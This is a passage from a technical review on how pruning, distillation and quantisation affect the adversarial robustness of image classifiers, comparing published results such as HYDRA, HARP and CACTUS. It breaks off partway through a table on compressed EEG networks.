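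Even the mask may be unnecessary at moderate sizes. Wang and colleagues pruned 90% of VGG16 by removing filters. The resulting thin network reached 41.20% robust accuracy when retrained from its inherited weights and 42.39% when trained from random weights. This contradicts Ye and colleagues' claim that a small network must start from a larger one, at least for networks of that size.

### Extra parameters during training only

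If small networks are hard to train robustly rather than too small to be robust, extra parameters that are removed after training should help. *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization*, by Li, Qiu and colleagues, uses this idea in a method called Twin-Rep. During training, each weight is the product of two trainable numbers. After training, each pair is multiplied into a single weight, so the final model is no larger than the original network.

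The doubled network can't represent anything new, because every product is one weight of the original. Any benefit must come from training. Part of the mechanism is ordinary weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squares $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. For a fixed product $p = w_1 w_2$, the smallest value of that sum is $2|p|$, so the penalty works like one on the absolute value of the weight and pushes unimportant weights all the way to zero. Pruning then removes weights that already had almost no effect.

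At 99% pruning on CIFAR-10, VGG16 pruned with Twin-Rep reached 42.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.8% clean accuracy, compared with 37.2% and 73.2% with HYDRA. In a wide residual network, the two methods' robust accuracy was nearly the same (42.9% and 42.8%). The difference also varied by network when Piras and colleagues retested the methods, with Twin-Rep scoring 2.9 points higher than HYDRA on VGG16 and 2.7 points lower on ResNet18.

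Distillation instead trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one, the teacher. If the teacher rates a picture as 70% truck and 25% car, the student learns more from this than from the label "truck" alone. Researchers first proposed distillation as a defence in its own right, but Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that it didn't stop. Later work cited in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) attributes the robustness to adversarial training and describes distillation as an efficient way to pass it on. Most current methods therefore train the student on adversarial images and take the labels from a robust teacher.

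Distillation often works better than plain adversarial training. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DARD*, found that their distilled students consistently beat adversarially trained networks of the same architecture in both clean and robust accuracy. But a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a stronger student. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, distilled several wide residual networks into a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and measured the robustness of teachers and students with AutoAttack. The first number in a teacher's name is its depth and the second is its width.

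| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% |
| WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% |

The smallest teacher in the table produced the worst student, which doesn't fit the usual explanation of a capacity gap, where a small student can't follow a much larger teacher. Lee and Chung found that the two bad teachers were overconfident, giving nearly certain answers even on the student's own adversarial images. The student could therefore learn little more from their probabilities than from the bare label. The students of these teachers then overfitted. Their robust accuracy on test images, measured with PGD, fell 5.4 and 7.0 points from its peak by the end of training, while students of the two good teachers lost at most 0.2 points.

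Lee and Chung tested whether confidence was the cause by mixing the true label into a good teacher's answers in growing proportions. As the proportion grew, the students became steadily less stable. Their remedy gives more weight to training images on which an attack on the student also affects the teacher. This improved robust accuracy over earlier distillation methods on three image datasets.

All four students have the same architecture and number of weights, yet the choice of teacher alone changed their robust accuracy by 11 points. That is as large as many of the losses researchers have attributed to pruning. But the best student is more than 21 points behind the best teacher, so distillation has not shown that a ResNet18 has enough capacity to represent what the largest network has learned.

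### Training with compression in mind

Some recent methods prepare a network for pruning from the start, so that it needs no repair afterwards. Xu and Singh (2025) describe one, CACTUS, in *Compression Aware Certified Training*. For every batch of images, CACTUS makes a pruned copy of the network from the current weights, with a pruning ratio chosen at random from 25%, 50% and 75%. It then computes the loss of the full network and of the copy, and updates their shared weights to lower both. The loss combines ordinary accuracy with a bound on the damage an attacker can do, so the method aims for verified robustness.

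Xu and Singh compared it with SABR, a strong method for verified training that does not account for compression. They pruned a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network by removing the smallest 70% of the weights in each layer.

| Perturbation limit | Training | Before pruning (clean / verified) | After pruning (clean / verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.21% / 62.83% | 73.31% / 57.27% |
| | CACTUS | 78.29% / 61.90% | 79.30% / 64.74% |
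| 8/255 | SABR | 52.38% / 35.13% | 49.96% / 31.73% |
| | CACTUS | 51.97% / 34.76% | 51.94% / 32.46% |

At the smaller limit, the preparation removed all of the loss. Both pruned networks have the same number of weights, so that number can't explain the 5.6 points that SABR lost. At 8/255, CACTUS kept its clean accuracy but lost 2.3 points of verified accuracy, so preparation helped clean accuracy more than robustness when the attacker was stronger.

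Xu and Singh also report a large lead over HYDRA, but that comparison is doubtful. They started HYDRA from a SABR network, yet they report only 72.88% clean and 61.45% verified accuracy for it at 2/255 before any pruning, well below SABR's own figures. Something other than the mask had already lowered its clean accuracy by more than six points.

*Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (He and Chen, 2026) presents C-SAM, a method that searches for a mask that still works when it changes slightly. C-SAM freezes the trained weights, gives each a mask value between zero and one, and adds random noise to these values during the search. It penalizes a mask when two noisy versions of it lead to different predictions. As with HYDRA, the starting mask values were important. On a set of face photographs, random values gave 59% certified accuracy, while values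 based on the size of the weights gave 74%.

C-SAM's certificates concern changes such as a different facial expression. The changed images are drawn at random, and no attacker searches for the worst case. HYDRA and adversarial training, which target worst-case changes to pixels, mostly did much worse than C-SAM on this test. C-SAM's results support the view that the choice of mask matters, but they provide no evidence about robustness to adversarial examples.

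### The advantage over magnitude pruning under one test

Designers of pruning methods usually report large gains over older rules. Piras and colleagues measured how much of those gains remains in a benchmark that tests 168 pruned models the same way. To make the comparison fairer, they trained HYDRA without the 500,000 extra images that Sehwag and colleagues had used.

Piras and colleagues noticed that few designers had compared their methods with a simple rule, so they added two versions of magnitude pruning. One removes the same share of weights from every layer, and the other uses LAMP, a formula that needs no extra training, to set a different share for each layer. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

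| Method | ResNet18, 90% | ResNet18, 99% | VGG16, 90% | VGG16, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, equal shares | 39.69% | 30.04% | 35.54% | 27.52% |
| Magnitude with LAMP | 42.19% | 36.98% | 40.12% | 33.07% |
| ADMM (Ye and colleagues) | 43.68% | 37.21% | 39.92% | 31.30% |
| HYDRA | 43.34% | 38.80% | 43.81% | 35.56% |
| Twin-Rep | 42.93% | 36.10% | 41.84% | 38.49% |
| FlyingBird | 46.49% | 42.02% | 43.95% | 40.49% |
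| HARP | 45.40% | 45.50% | 42.83% | 42.02% |

At 99% sparsity, HYDRA beats equal-share magnitude pruning by 8.8 points with ResNet18 and 8.0 with VGG16, much as in the original paper. Its lead over LAMP is only 1.8 and 2.5 points. The ADMM method matches LAMP on ResNet18 and does worse on VGG16. Much of magnitude pruning's apparent weakness therefore came from removing the same share of weights from every layer.

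The two strongest methods, HARP and FlyingBird, both adjust each layer's share of the remaining weights as they prune. HARP scores weights much as HYDRA does but also learns the layer shares, and at 99% pruning it is more than six points ahead of HYDRA on both networks. FlyingBird ranks weights by magnitude, but it removes and restores them throughout training, so it can reverse early mistakes. Its results suggest that how weights are distributed across layers, and whether pruning choices can be revised, matter more than how a method scores each weight.

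These differences depend on the training and the attack as well as the pruning rule. HARP's unpruned networks were already 2.6 and 2.3 points more robust than HYDRA's because their designers had trained them differently, and Piras and colleagues don't give the unpruned accuracies for the two magnitude baselines. AutoAttack lowered Twin-Rep's published robust accuracy on ResNet18 at 90% pruning from 49.3% to 42.9%, and RobustBird's from 49.1% to 43.4%. These corrections of about six points are larger than most gaps between neighbouring rows in the table.

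Even so, no method avoided losses under extreme pruning. HARP lost a few points on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the robust accuracy of its ResNet18 fell from 46.0% at 95% pruning to 34.4% at 99%, although its clean accuracy was above 93%. On ImageNet, HARP fell from 23.4% at 90% pruning to 12.6% at 99%, and HYDRA fell from 21.4% to 10.4%. The better pruning rule added about two points there, while going from 90% to 99% pruning lowered both methods' results by about eleven.

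## The case that moderate sparsity helps robustness

Researchers who prune robust networks mostly try to limit the loss of robustness, but others argue that moderate pruning makes a network harder to attack and that robustness falls only past some threshold. In the 2018 workshop paper, moderate pruning slightly raised the robust accuracy of a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, an early hint of this effect. If such a threshold exists, a shortage of capacity could explain the loss of robustness beyond it, but not the gains before it.

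### Networks with standard training

Guo and colleagues trained ten copies each of two small networks on MNIST and two deeper ones on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training. They then repeatedly pruned the smallest weights and retrained. They measured robustness as accuracy under FGSM and as the average straight-line distance an attack had to move an image to fool the network. Both measures rose with sparsity up to a threshold, which is visible in their graphs but not given as a number.

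They also compared two extremely sparse MNIST networks with their dense originals. They estimated how far an input must move before its predicted label changes, using DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point where this happens.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under FGSM | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | none | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| | 98.21% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | none | 78.9% | 2.72 |
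| | 99.07% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

LeNet-300-100 pruned by 98.21% is more robust than the original network by one measure and less robust by the other. The threshold therefore depends on the measure, much as the critical compression ratio does.

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues kept all the weights but added a penalty that made more of the units output zero. As the share of inactive units feeding LeNet-5's last layer went from 51% to 97.5% and then 99.6%, accuracy under FGSM rose from 73.9% to 77.3% and then fell to 67.4%. Clean accuracy stayed between 99.1% and 99.2%. Robustness can evidently rise and fall even when the number of weights doesn't change.

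Jordao and Pedrini removed whole filters or layers. The gain under FGSM in their 56-layer residual network came from cutting only 10% of the filters, and five rules for choosing the filters gave gains of 3.0 to 4.3 points. Pavlitska and colleagues consider retraining crucial and point out that both studies retrained their networks after pruning. But Jordao and Pedrini also removed filters one at a time without retraining. For 80% of the filters, this raised accuracy under FGSM and lowered clean accuracy by at most one point, although they counted any gain, however small.

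*Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021) reports small robustness gains from mild pruning across many attacks, attack strengths and pruning methods, again without adversarial training. The gains were larger under $\ell_2$ attacks.

Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) found in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* that pruning changed robustness little. They removed 10% to 50% of the filters from networks with four different architectures, all trained the standard way, and tested them with seven attacks. Accuracy under most attacks stayed within a few points of the original. One pruning rule raised accuracy under PGD by about 11 points in two networks at 10% pruning, but the gain disappeared at 20%.

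This benchmark is weak evidence that pruning leaves robustness unchanged. Vora and colleagues made their adversarial images by attacking the unpruned network, then tested the pruned ones on the same images. Attacking a pruned network directly can do more damage. In Jordao and Pedrini's experiments, the pruned residual network correctly labelled about a third of the images made to fool the unpruned version, but only a quarter of those made to fool the pruned network itself. The benchmark's PGD attack also had a limit of 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about 77/255. The unpruned CIFAR-10 networks scored only 7% to 8% under it, which is worse than guessing, so pruning could hardly have lowered their robustness further.

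### Domain-aware pruning

Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026) report a much larger gain in *Domain-Aware Pruning*. Their method is for networks that will be used on kinds of images absent from their training data. They trained a ResNet-50 on several styles of image, such as photographs and cartoons, and then checked whether each weight's gradients had the same sign in every style. The method favours keeping weights whose gradients agree, since agreement suggests that a weight is useful for all the styles. The weights stay frozen while training adjusts the mask.

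The table gives accuracy on PACS, a dataset with four styles, for the styles that the network saw in training.

| Attack | Dense | 80% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| none | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| FGSM, 2/255 | 80.5% | 88.4% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 65.1% | 71.5% |
| PGD, 2/255 | 35.5% | 69.3% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 15.7% | 40.7% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 5.7% | 12.4% |

Pruning nearly doubled accuracy under PGD at a perturbation limit of 2/255, without lowering clean accuracy. At the usual limit of 8/255, most of the gain disappeared, and on styles left out of training the pruned network did slightly worse than the dense one (4.1% against 4.4%). On a second dataset, OfficeHome, accuracy under PGD at 2/255 rose from 19.1% to 34.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.0% to 78.3%.

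The dense network's results also show why gains under FGSM are weak evidence of robustness. At 8/255, it scored 65.1% under FGSM but 5.7% under PGD. The small gains that Guo et al. and Jordao and Pedrini measured with one-step attacks could easily disappear under a stronger attack.

PGD may exaggerate the gain from domain-aware pruning. Lee and Chandrakasan found that pruning one network with standard training seemed to help under PGD but made almost no difference under a corrected attack. Sazdar and colleagues used at most ten steps of PGD and no gradient-free attack, so their result needs the same check. They also tested no other pruning rule under attack, so the gain may come from training a mask for 100,000 steps rather than from comparing styles. They suggest that attackers may exploit the weights most responsive to style, but acknowledge that sensitivity to style is different from vulnerability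 to attack.

### Networks with adversarial training

*Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, by Wang and colleagues, extends the claim to adversarially trained networks. The group trained each network against PGD at 8/255, pruned it once, retrained it adversarially and tested it with 100-step PGD. The results below are for the method that ranks all the weights together, with clean accuracy listed before robust accuracy.

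| Images | Network | Unpruned | 30% pruned | 60% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 82.8% / 49.4% | 81.9% / 46.6% | 84.7% / 49.6% | 83.9% / 47.1% |
| | VGG16 | 78.6% / 44.7% | 80.4% / 44.2% | 80.3% / 43.5% | 79.8% / 44.4% |
| | DenseNet-BC | 76.0% / 44.3% | 74.7% / 43.4% | 73.2% / 42.9% | 65.2% / 36.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet18 | 41.9% / 14.4% | 43.2% / 15.8% | 42.8% / 16.1% | 42.2% / 17.3% |
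| | DenseNet121 | 49.5% / 19.7% | 48.2% / 20.5% | 49.0% / 19.9% | 47.0% / 18.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that sparse weights improve robustness, but their results differ sharply between datasets. Across their four one-shot pruning methods, only 4 of the 31 pruned CIFAR-10 networks were more robust than their originals, and the largest gain was half a point. On Tiny-ImageNet, 14 of 19 were more robust, and the largest gain was 2.8 points. Some of these gains may come from the second round of adversarial training, which only the pruned networks received.

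Overfitting could explain the difference between the datasets. Tiny-ImageNet has 500 training images per class while CIFAR-10 has 5,000, so a large network can more easily learn peculiarities of the Tiny-ImageNet training images that don't carry over to new ones. Pruning would then help by limiting what the network can memorise.

*Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022), which introduced the RobustBird and FlyingBird methods, reports that dense networks have much higher robust accuracy on training images than on new ones, and that suitable sparsity greatly reduces this gap while keeping accuracy competitive. But a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a more robust network. If robust accuracy falls from 90% to 70% on training images and stays at 48% on new ones, the gap shrinks from 42 points to 22, but the network is no harder to attack.

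### Smaller weights

Wang and colleagues attribute the robustness gain to weights that are closer to zero. They use a theorem that bounds the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two labels' scores by the product of the norms of the network's weight matrices, so smaller weights lower the bound. They extend the argument to the number of nonzero weights, but the theorem covers only two norms, and neither counts nonzero weights. Smaller weights also don't always make a network more robust, since halving every weight in the last layer halves the Lipschitz constant but doesn't move the decision boundary.

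Wang and colleagues also tested the idea without making the final network smaller. They took a trained sparse network, restored the missing weights to their initial values and trained the full network further. The resulting VGG16 was the most robust in the study, with 47.5% robust accuracy and 81.4% clean accuracy, compared with 44.7% and 78.6% after ordinary adversarial training. ResNet18 gained about one percentage point on each measure. The weights of these networks were closer to zero than usual, as the theory predicts, but the networks may also have benefited from a better starting point.

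Guo and colleagues have a related theorem about deleting weights at random, in which an upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant near an image falls as sparsity rises. In the proof, however, the bound falls only because random deletion becomes more likely to switch off every unit in the last hidden layer. A network in that state resists attack perfectly, but only because it no longer responds to the image and gives the same scores to every image nearby.

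Pruning can also raise verified robust accuracy, as it did for one of HYDRA's networks trained with CROWN-IBP and for CACTUS at a limit of 2/255. Vora and colleagues describe a 2022 algorithm by Li, Chen and others that removes the neurons whose behaviour is least stable under attack. If a ReLU unit may be on or off within the perturbation limit, the verifier has to allow for both, which loosens its bounds. Removing such units can tighten the bounds and so raise verified accuracy, even if the network's true robustness stays the same.

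### Features that share neurons

Another explanation concerns how a network represents features. A feature is a property of the input, such as stripes or a wheel, that a layer represents as a direction in the space of its outputs. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can represent more features if their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

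When feature directions overlap, a feature that is present also slightly activates others that are absent. The network can learn negative biases that cancel these small activations. But an attacker can add small amounts of many features at once, chosen so that their combined effect on one target feature is larger than the bias can cancel.

The size of this effect depends on how crowded the layer is. Suppose $k$ features, each represented by a vector of length 1, are spread as evenly as possible over $m$ dimensions. The squared overlaps between one feature and all the others then add up, on average, to

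$$\frac{k}{m} - 1$$

For 100 features in 20 dimensions, this is 4. One other feature of strength 1 typically disturbs a given feature by about 0.2. A perturbation of length 1, spread over all 99 others in the most harmful proportions, disturbs it by about 2, ten times as much.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small networks that compress a list of features into fewer units and are trained to reconstruct it. Vulnerability to attack closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 30 networks, each with 100 features and 20 units, and varied how often each feature was present. When features were rarer, the networks represented more of them and mostly became easier to attack.

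They also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks, the standard network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. But robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

The evidence from real classifiers is less direct, because nobody knows the full list of features in one. Gorton and Lewis applied sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's output from a few features at a time, to ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. The reconstructions were better for more robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could also be better because a robust network carries less information about the image.

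In the last stage of the network, clean images activated an average of 126 of the autoencoder's features, compared with 128 for images attacked with FGSM and 351 for images attacked with PGD. This fits the idea that strong attacks work through many features at once, but it doesn't show that superposition makes the attacks possible, because Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness.

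### Which features a robust network keeps

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same kind of toy network to find out which features adversarial training removes. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong, with values up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values up to 0.2. Elimadi trained networks at four levels of sparsity, where sparsity is the probability that a feature is absent from an input. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels, while standard training dropped none at the two highest levels.

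The sizes involved make the match less surprising. When features are absent 90% of the time, an average input has a length of about 9.5. The attacker could use a tenth of that, about 0.95, which is more than enough to erase a weak feature or create one that isn't there. The loss is the squared error, so a missing weak feature adds at most 0.04 to it, while a missing strong one can add 36. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels from the range where adversarial training drops more features than standard training does.

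The toy network has to reproduce its input, so a feature's value depends on its strength, but in a classifier, a weak feature such as a faint texture might be the best clue for telling two kinds of animal apart. Dropping it could greatly reduce clean accuracy. Elimadi acknowledges that the toy setting only approximates fragile features in real images. These experiments also used an attack with a single gradient step, as did the main toy experiments of Gorton and Lewis.

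### Two opposite implications for capacity

If a network has to keep all its features, making it narrower increases the interference between them. With 100 features, going from 20 units to 10 raises the worst disturbance a perturbation of length 1 can cause from about 2 to about 3. The typical disturbance from one other feature rises only from 0.2 to 0.3, which the biases may still cancel. Clean accuracy could then survive while robustness falls, as the capacity explanation predicts. Gorton and Lewis make the related argument that superposition lets a network imitate a much larger one, so a network that gives up superposition to become robust loses capacity.

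But a robust network may not need all those features. If it keeps only the 30 strong ones, the worst disturbance is about 0.7 with 20 units and 1.4 with 10. The robust network could therefore lose half its width and still have less interference than the full-width network with 100 features. On this reasoning, robustness may need less capacity, because the network has fewer features to represent.

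Which effect is larger depends on how many features the task needs once the fragile ones are gone. Most adversarially trained networks have lower clean accuracy, which suggests that at least some of the discarded features were useful. The kind of pruning should matter too, because removing filters reduces the number of dimensions the features share, while removing single weights may not.

Superposition could also produce a threshold. Light pruning might mostly remove weak features that an attacker could exploit, while heavier pruning would crowd the remaining features together. Testing this would require measuring features and interference in the same network before and after pruning, which neither Gorton and Lewis nor Elimadi did.

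## What different kinds of compression show

Different kinds of compression remove different things from a network, so comparing them can help distinguish the explanations. If robustness depends on the number of weights, two compressed versions with the same number of weights should be equally robust. If the cause is sensitivity concentrated in a few neurons, removing whole filters should do more harm than removing the same number of weights individually. If capacity in bits determines robustness, coarse quantisation should reduce it even though the network keeps every weight.

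### Filters and single weights

*A Tunable Robust Pruning Framework Through Dynamic Network Rewiring of DNNs* (Kundu, Nazemi and colleagues, 2020) tested both kinds of pruning with the same training method. The network is sparse from the start. After each pass over the data, the method removes the smallest weights and restores others, mostly in layers where recent gradients have been large. To prune structurally, it removes and restores whole channels instead. The loss counts clean and PGD-perturbed images equally.

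With VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, single-weight pruning compressed the network about 20-fold with little loss of clean or robust accuracy. Channel pruning managed only about a tenth of that. The difference was even larger for VGG16 on Tiny-ImageNet:

| Pruning | Compression ratio | Channels left | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 100% | 50.91% | 13.87% |
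| single weights | 20.63 | 98.52% | 51.71% | 14.46% |
| channels | 1.45 | 74% | 51.09% | 13.54% |

Parameter count can't explain this, because the network with far fewer weights is slightly more robust. But clean accuracy followed the same trend. When Kundu and colleagues trained on clean images only, single-weight pruning reached 2.7 to 7.2 times the compression of channel pruning. The channel-pruned networks also made more errors in all five comparisons, so the compression gap would be wider at equal accuracy. Removing channels therefore seems to harm networks in general.

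Sehwag and colleagues found a similar difference in VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Removing half the filters lowered robust accuracy from 51.9% to 34.7% with magnitude pruning and to 38.0% with HYDRA. If every layer loses half its filters, about a quarter of the weights remain, or 3.8 million. Yet when HYDRA removed individual weights instead, the network had 41.7% robust accuracy with only 153,000 weights left.

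Clean accuracy fell further than robust accuracy. With HYDRA it dropped from 82.7% to 52.9%, a relative loss of 36%, compared with 27% for robust accuracy. These losses also look too large to be an unavoidable result of narrowing the network, since Ye and colleagues pruned a ResNet18 to half its width and lost less than two points in both clean and robust accuracy. Much of the damage may come from poor retraining.

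Filter pruning may do more harm because sensitivity is concentrated in some filters, or because it reduces the network's capacity, if capacity is measured by width. The Tiny-ImageNet network pruned to a twentieth of its weights still had nearly all its channels, while the channel-pruned one lost a quarter of them. Concentrated sensitivity would be the more likely explanation if robustness fell out of proportion to clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues saw this when they removed filters on MNIST, but the CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet results don't show it.

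### How rounding hides gradients

Quantisation can reduce the precision of the weights, the activations (the values that units pass to the next layer), or both. This makes robustness harder to measure, because a rounding function is flat except at sudden jumps. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow, even if a slightly larger change would cross a jump and alter the network's answer. Researchers usually get around this by rounding in the forward calculation but ignoring the rounding when they compute gradients, so the attacker has only an approximate direction to follow.

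Gradients can also vanish when only the weights are coarse. In a binary network, every weight is 1 or −1, which is far larger than a typical weight, so the scores for the labels can become very large. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the scores equals the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. If there are two labels and the correct one's score is higher by 20, the other label's probability is about 0.000000002. A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds the correct label's probability to exactly 1, and the gradient can disappear. Dividing the scores by 10 keeps the predicted label the same but reduces the difference to 2, which raises the other label's probability to 12% and gives the attacker a gradient again.

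*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) uses this idea in an attack that chooses the scaling factor automatically, for example by finding the value at which the gradient responds most strongly to small changes in the image. With binary weights and standard training, a ResNet18 had 26.98% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ordinary PGD and a VGG16 had 47.32%, while the full-precision versions had almost zero. Twenty random restarts lowered the binary networks' accuracy only to 17.91% and 38.49%, but the new attack lowered both to 0.00%.

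Adversarial images made for the full-precision network fooled the binary networks more often than PGD run directly on the binary networks did. An attacker who can see a network's weights should do at least as well as one who can't, so this result also suggests that the direct attack was failing.

The early literature should be read with this in mind. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, reported that binary networks resisted some attacks better than full-precision ones, though they already suspected that hidden gradients were partly responsible. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the 2019 work that introduced defensive quantisation found that ordinary quantisation of activations was not robust. Rounding can erase a small perturbation, but it enlarges one that earlier layers have amplified enough to cross a rounding step. Defensive quantisation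 therefore limits how much the layers can amplify their input, which is also the aim of methods based on operator norms.

### Fewer bits with adversarial training

Adversarially trained binary networks have some robustness, though less than full-precision ones. Gupta and Ajanthan trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 against PGD at 8/255, both at full precision and with weights made binary by three different methods. Under the strongest attack on each network, the full-precision version had 47.17% robust accuracy and the binary ones had 39.34%, 40.67% and 42.14%. Correcting the attack mattered much less here, lowering each result by two points or less.

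Each binary network has as many weights as the original, so parameter count can't explain a loss of five to eight points. The cause could be too few bits, or it could be training difficulty, since a binary weight can change only by flipping its sign. According to *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), binary networks are hard to train adversarially and gain less from it than full-precision ones.

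Gupta and Ajanthan don't give the clean accuracy of their adversarially trained networks, so their results can't show which accuracy suffers more. Galloway and colleagues' MNIST results offer a hint. They trained networks of three widths against PGD and tested them with FGSM at a limit of 0.3:

| Filters in the first layer | Full precision | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 80.2% | 67% |
| 128 | 82.9% | 74.3% |
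| 256 | 85% | 85.6% |

In the narrowest network, using binary weights and activations lowered robust accuracy by 13 points. In a very similar pair of networks, the binary one's clean accuracy was only about 0.3 points lower. The robustness gap disappeared at the greatest width, as one would expect if extra weights can compensate for lower precision. The widest binary network has up to 16 times as many weights as the narrowest full-precision one, but each is 1/32 the size, so its binary layers need at most half the storage. It was still more robust than the full-precision network, so equal numbers of bits don't guarantee equal robustness. However, robustness was measured only against a single-step attack.

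In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) measured clean and robust accuracy at several levels of precision. They rounded the weights and activations of a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with PGD at 8/255. The table lists clean accuracy first, then robust accuracy. In the distillation rows, the small network learned from a robust teacher without training on adversarial images.

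| Training during quantisation | Starting weights | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial | random | 76.30% / 46.83% | 74.41% / 46.79% | 72.17% / 45.83% |
| adversarial | robust network | 77.46% / 46.34% | 77.41% / 47.36% | 76.18% / 48.48% |
| none | robust network | 77.06% / 46.43% | 76.95% / 46.58% | 76.16% / 47.84% |
| distillation | random | 72.18% / 40.66% | 74.26% / 34.75% | 74.21% / 34.58% |
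| distillation | robust network | 76.71% / 47.87% | 76.72% / 48.16% | 74.40% / 45.10% |
| standard | robust network | 90.93% / 0.00% | 90.48% / 0.03% | 88.95% / 0.10% |

With adversarial training from random weights, going from 32 bits to 4 lowered clean accuracy by 4.1 points and robust accuracy by 1.0. With distillation from random weights, the same change raised clean accuracy by 2.0 points and lowered robust accuracy by 6.1. At 3 bits, the distilled network's robust accuracy was 10.7 points lower than at 32 bits, while its clean accuracy was still slightly higher. Both cases use the same architecture and numbers of bits, so whether robust or clean accuracy falls first depends on the training.

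The last row helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Fine-tuning a robust network on ordinary images while quantising it destroys its robustness at any precision, so a study that does this measures the effect of the fine-tuning rather than the quantisation. Li and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to such differences in procedure.

Some of their figures may still be too high. When they rounded a robust network without further training, its robust accuracy rose from 46.43% to 47.84%. Rounding adds errors that the network wasn't trained to handle, so the rise more likely means that PGD became less effective. The same problem would make the distilled networks' loss of robustness look smaller than it is, so the finding that they lost robustness is more reliable. At 2 bits, none of the adversarially trained networks converged.

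Sehwag and colleagues combined pruning with quantisation and report that 8-bit rounding lowers clean and robust accuracy by less than 0.5 points each, even after 99% pruning. They tested robustness with images made to fool the 32-bit network and with the Square attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help fool the network. They didn't use PGD because it needs gradients, which the quantised network doesn't provide.

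| VGG16 | Bits | Clean accuracy | Images made for the 32-bit network | Square attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unpruned | 12 | 82.7% | 60.8% | 64.1% |
| | 8 | 82.5% | 62.1% | 71.7% |
| | 6 | 81.2% | 61.0% | 75.4% |
| 99% pruned | 12 | 73.1% | 49.4% | 52.4% |
| | 8 | 72.7% | 51.0% | 61.2% |
| | 6 | 72.5% | 50.6% | 65.4% |

Robust accuracy under the Square attack rises by 11 to 13 points as precision falls, which is hard to believe. A coarsely rounded network may give the same scores before and after a small change to the input, which leaves the attack nothing to guide its search. Both attacks are also weak, since the unpruned network scores 51.9% under PGD at full precision. The experiment shows that clean accuracy survives 8-bit rounding, but it provides little evidence about robustness.

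A newer study, *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), trained quantised networks to resist adversarial patches, which change a small area of the image by any amount. On ImageNet, its method kept the attack's success rate low at every precision from 32 bits to 2. This shows that a network can learn a defence even at low precision, though resistance to patches doesn't establish resistance to small changes across the whole image.

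### Standard training and language models

Recent work on networks with standard training finds no consistent effect of low precision on robustness. *ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared seven kinds of binary ResNet18 with a full-precision one. Averaged over five attacks that use the network's gradients, the binary networks kept 6% to 21% of their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the full-precision network kept 32%. On ImageNet, with different perturbation limits, the binary networks kept 27% to 51% and the full-precision network kept 14%. In tests on ten ImageNet classes, the binary network became more robust than the full-precision one when there were fewer training images per class or when both networks were an eighth of their usual width. None of these tests corrects for hidden gradients.

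Rehman and Shafique (2026) did check for them in *AERIAL*. They compressed two small networks that use electrical brain signals (EEG) to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. Both networks had standard training, so the study can't show how adversarially trained ones respond. The results below are for one of the two networks, EEGNet, under 20 steps of PGD.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
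|---|---|---|
| full precision | 57.39% | 22.83% |
| 50% pruned | 58.38% | 23.60% |
| 70% pruned | 25.96% | 24.01% |
| 8-bit, rounded after training | 57.42% | 22.57% |
| 8-bit, trained with rounding | 57.45% | 22.52% |

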